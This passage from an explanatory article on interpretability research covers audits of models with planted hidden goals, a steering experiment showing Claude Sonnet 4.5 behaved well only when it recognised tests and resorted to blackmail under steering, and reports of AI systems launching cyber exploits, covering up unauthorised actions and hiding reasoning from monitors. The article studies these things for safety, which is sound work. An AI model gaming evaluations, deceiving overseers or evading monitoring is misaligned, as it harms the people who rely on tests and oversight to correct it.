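| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, the last three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

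White-box tools helped only on the easier models. For models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The rate hardly changed for models trained with transcripts. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group. Sheshadri and colleagues recorded the strongest autoencoder features on 50 generic questions, which might have revealed little about a behaviour that appears only in particular contexts.

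A tool could also produce good evidence without helping the agent. Some agents rarely used the tool. Others couldn't separate useful output from noise, or saw relevant evidence but failed to turn it into a guess. Broad methods produce a lot of output, so they depend heavily on a person or agent who can study the promising parts closely.

These success rates probably overstate how useful the audits would be on an ordinary model. Every model in the benchmark had something hidden in it, and the agent was not penalized for nine wrong guesses. The results therefore don't show how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model, the error that overwhelmed the hypothetical scan.

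The way researchers plant a secret also affects how easy it is to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) ran a similar audit on models with planted biases and found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model stated its bias and how often a black-box audit succeeded. An auditor may therefore score high because the models it tested readily stated their biases. A model that had learned on its own to conceal a goal might be much less forthcoming, but there are no confirmed examples to test this on.

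### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers have also used internal evidence to assess commercial models before release. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in situations it classified as tests.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a way to make the model treat the tests as real. According to Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's change of strategy, they compared the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" with those on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user". The difference between the two gives a direction, *v*, which they subtracted from the model's activations during the alignment tests:

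v = h(test) − h(real use)

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With this steering, the model behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases.

The result is good evidence that the 0% score was misleading, but the 8% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. The steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and the DeepMind statement calls current alignment tests highly contrived. The direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could directly cause some of the bad behaviour. The statement describes this as doubtful here but important to check.

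The result is harder to interpret because several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't make it resort to blackmail. Under those directions, the model may still have represented the situation as a test without saying so. Alternatively, the direction that did increase blackmail may have changed something besides test awareness. A more detailed account of how the model uses the information that it is in a test could help distinguish these explanations.

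The method solved a practical problem even without that account. Nanda said that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this purpose, and the DeepMind team notes that sparse autoencoders did no better than a direction taken from one pair of prompts. The method's success supports the claim that the model has a representation of being tested that affects what it does, but doesn't establish that the model has no other way to recognise a test.

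More recent assessments have repeatedly examined things a model doesn't say, such as the unspoken beliefs about being tested in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in November 2026, found it much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Because such reasoning doesn't appear in the output, the finding is a reason to examine the model's internals, but it did not come from examining them.

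### Changed priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The DeepMind team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but by December 2025 it was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complicated environments.

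The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the argument. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstructed activations, but couldn't say what a given improvement was good for. It learned more from trying to use them. For example, the team expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

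The team now chooses a long-term aim, then a "proxy task", a problem on current models that should show progress towards that aim. If the aim is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model that has it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning and training probes, and develop something more complicated only when those fail. For open-ended exploration, the team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is worth pursuing.

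A proxy task, such as finding a planted goal, can still require understanding, but it can also mislead. According to the statement, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but fail on real strategic deception.

This approach suits claims about why a model did something, or about whether it contains a particular mechanism. It largely abandons the goal of showing that no such mechanism exists. In the talk, Nanda said it was a narrow view of interpretability to think its purpose is to fully reverse-engineer a model and be sure it contains no deception. He preferred the example of a model caught putting a serious vulnerability into monitoring code. Someone then has to establish whether the model was confused or acting deliberately before anyone will respond properly.

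Nanda's doubts about guarantees go beyond the work needed to obtain them. In his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The DeepMind team no longer thinks that working with a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than other methods. Nanda said in the interview that people need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. He has become particularly keen on probes, which he called boring but effective.

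In their statement, the DeepMind researchers are most sympathetic to the objection that important discoveries often come from curiosity, without a plan for using them. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would make possible, and would have done worse if they had considered only ideas likely to be useful within ten years. The researchers admit this might be true and disagree among themselves about how much such work to do. They want ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, judged by what people can do with it. Leo Gao, who published a defence of full understanding four days after the statement, expects a deeper account to hold up better when models change.

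Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the company's team had long focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had moved substantially towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring models for misaligned thinking they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

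Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have recently directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigating such a case often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" or what in its context led it to act. These questions concern a known behaviour on known inputs, and a detailed study of one incident can answer them without describing the rest of the model.

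Monitoring requires a different kind of breadth, covering everything a model does in training and use. It has the same problem as the hypothetical scan, since most of the conversations a monitor flags will be false positives if real misconduct is rare. Someone will then need a more careful method to sort through them.

The two laboratories now have similar aims but give different weight to looking inside models. In 2025 the DeepMind team found that reading a model's written reasoning was often enough, as with Gemini and the shutdown script. Lindsey expects this to become less reliable. He cites the finding about Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's report that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that trend continues, researchers who "try the simplest method first" will more often end up using probes and other internal methods, because reading the written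 reasoning, the simplest method, will no longer work.
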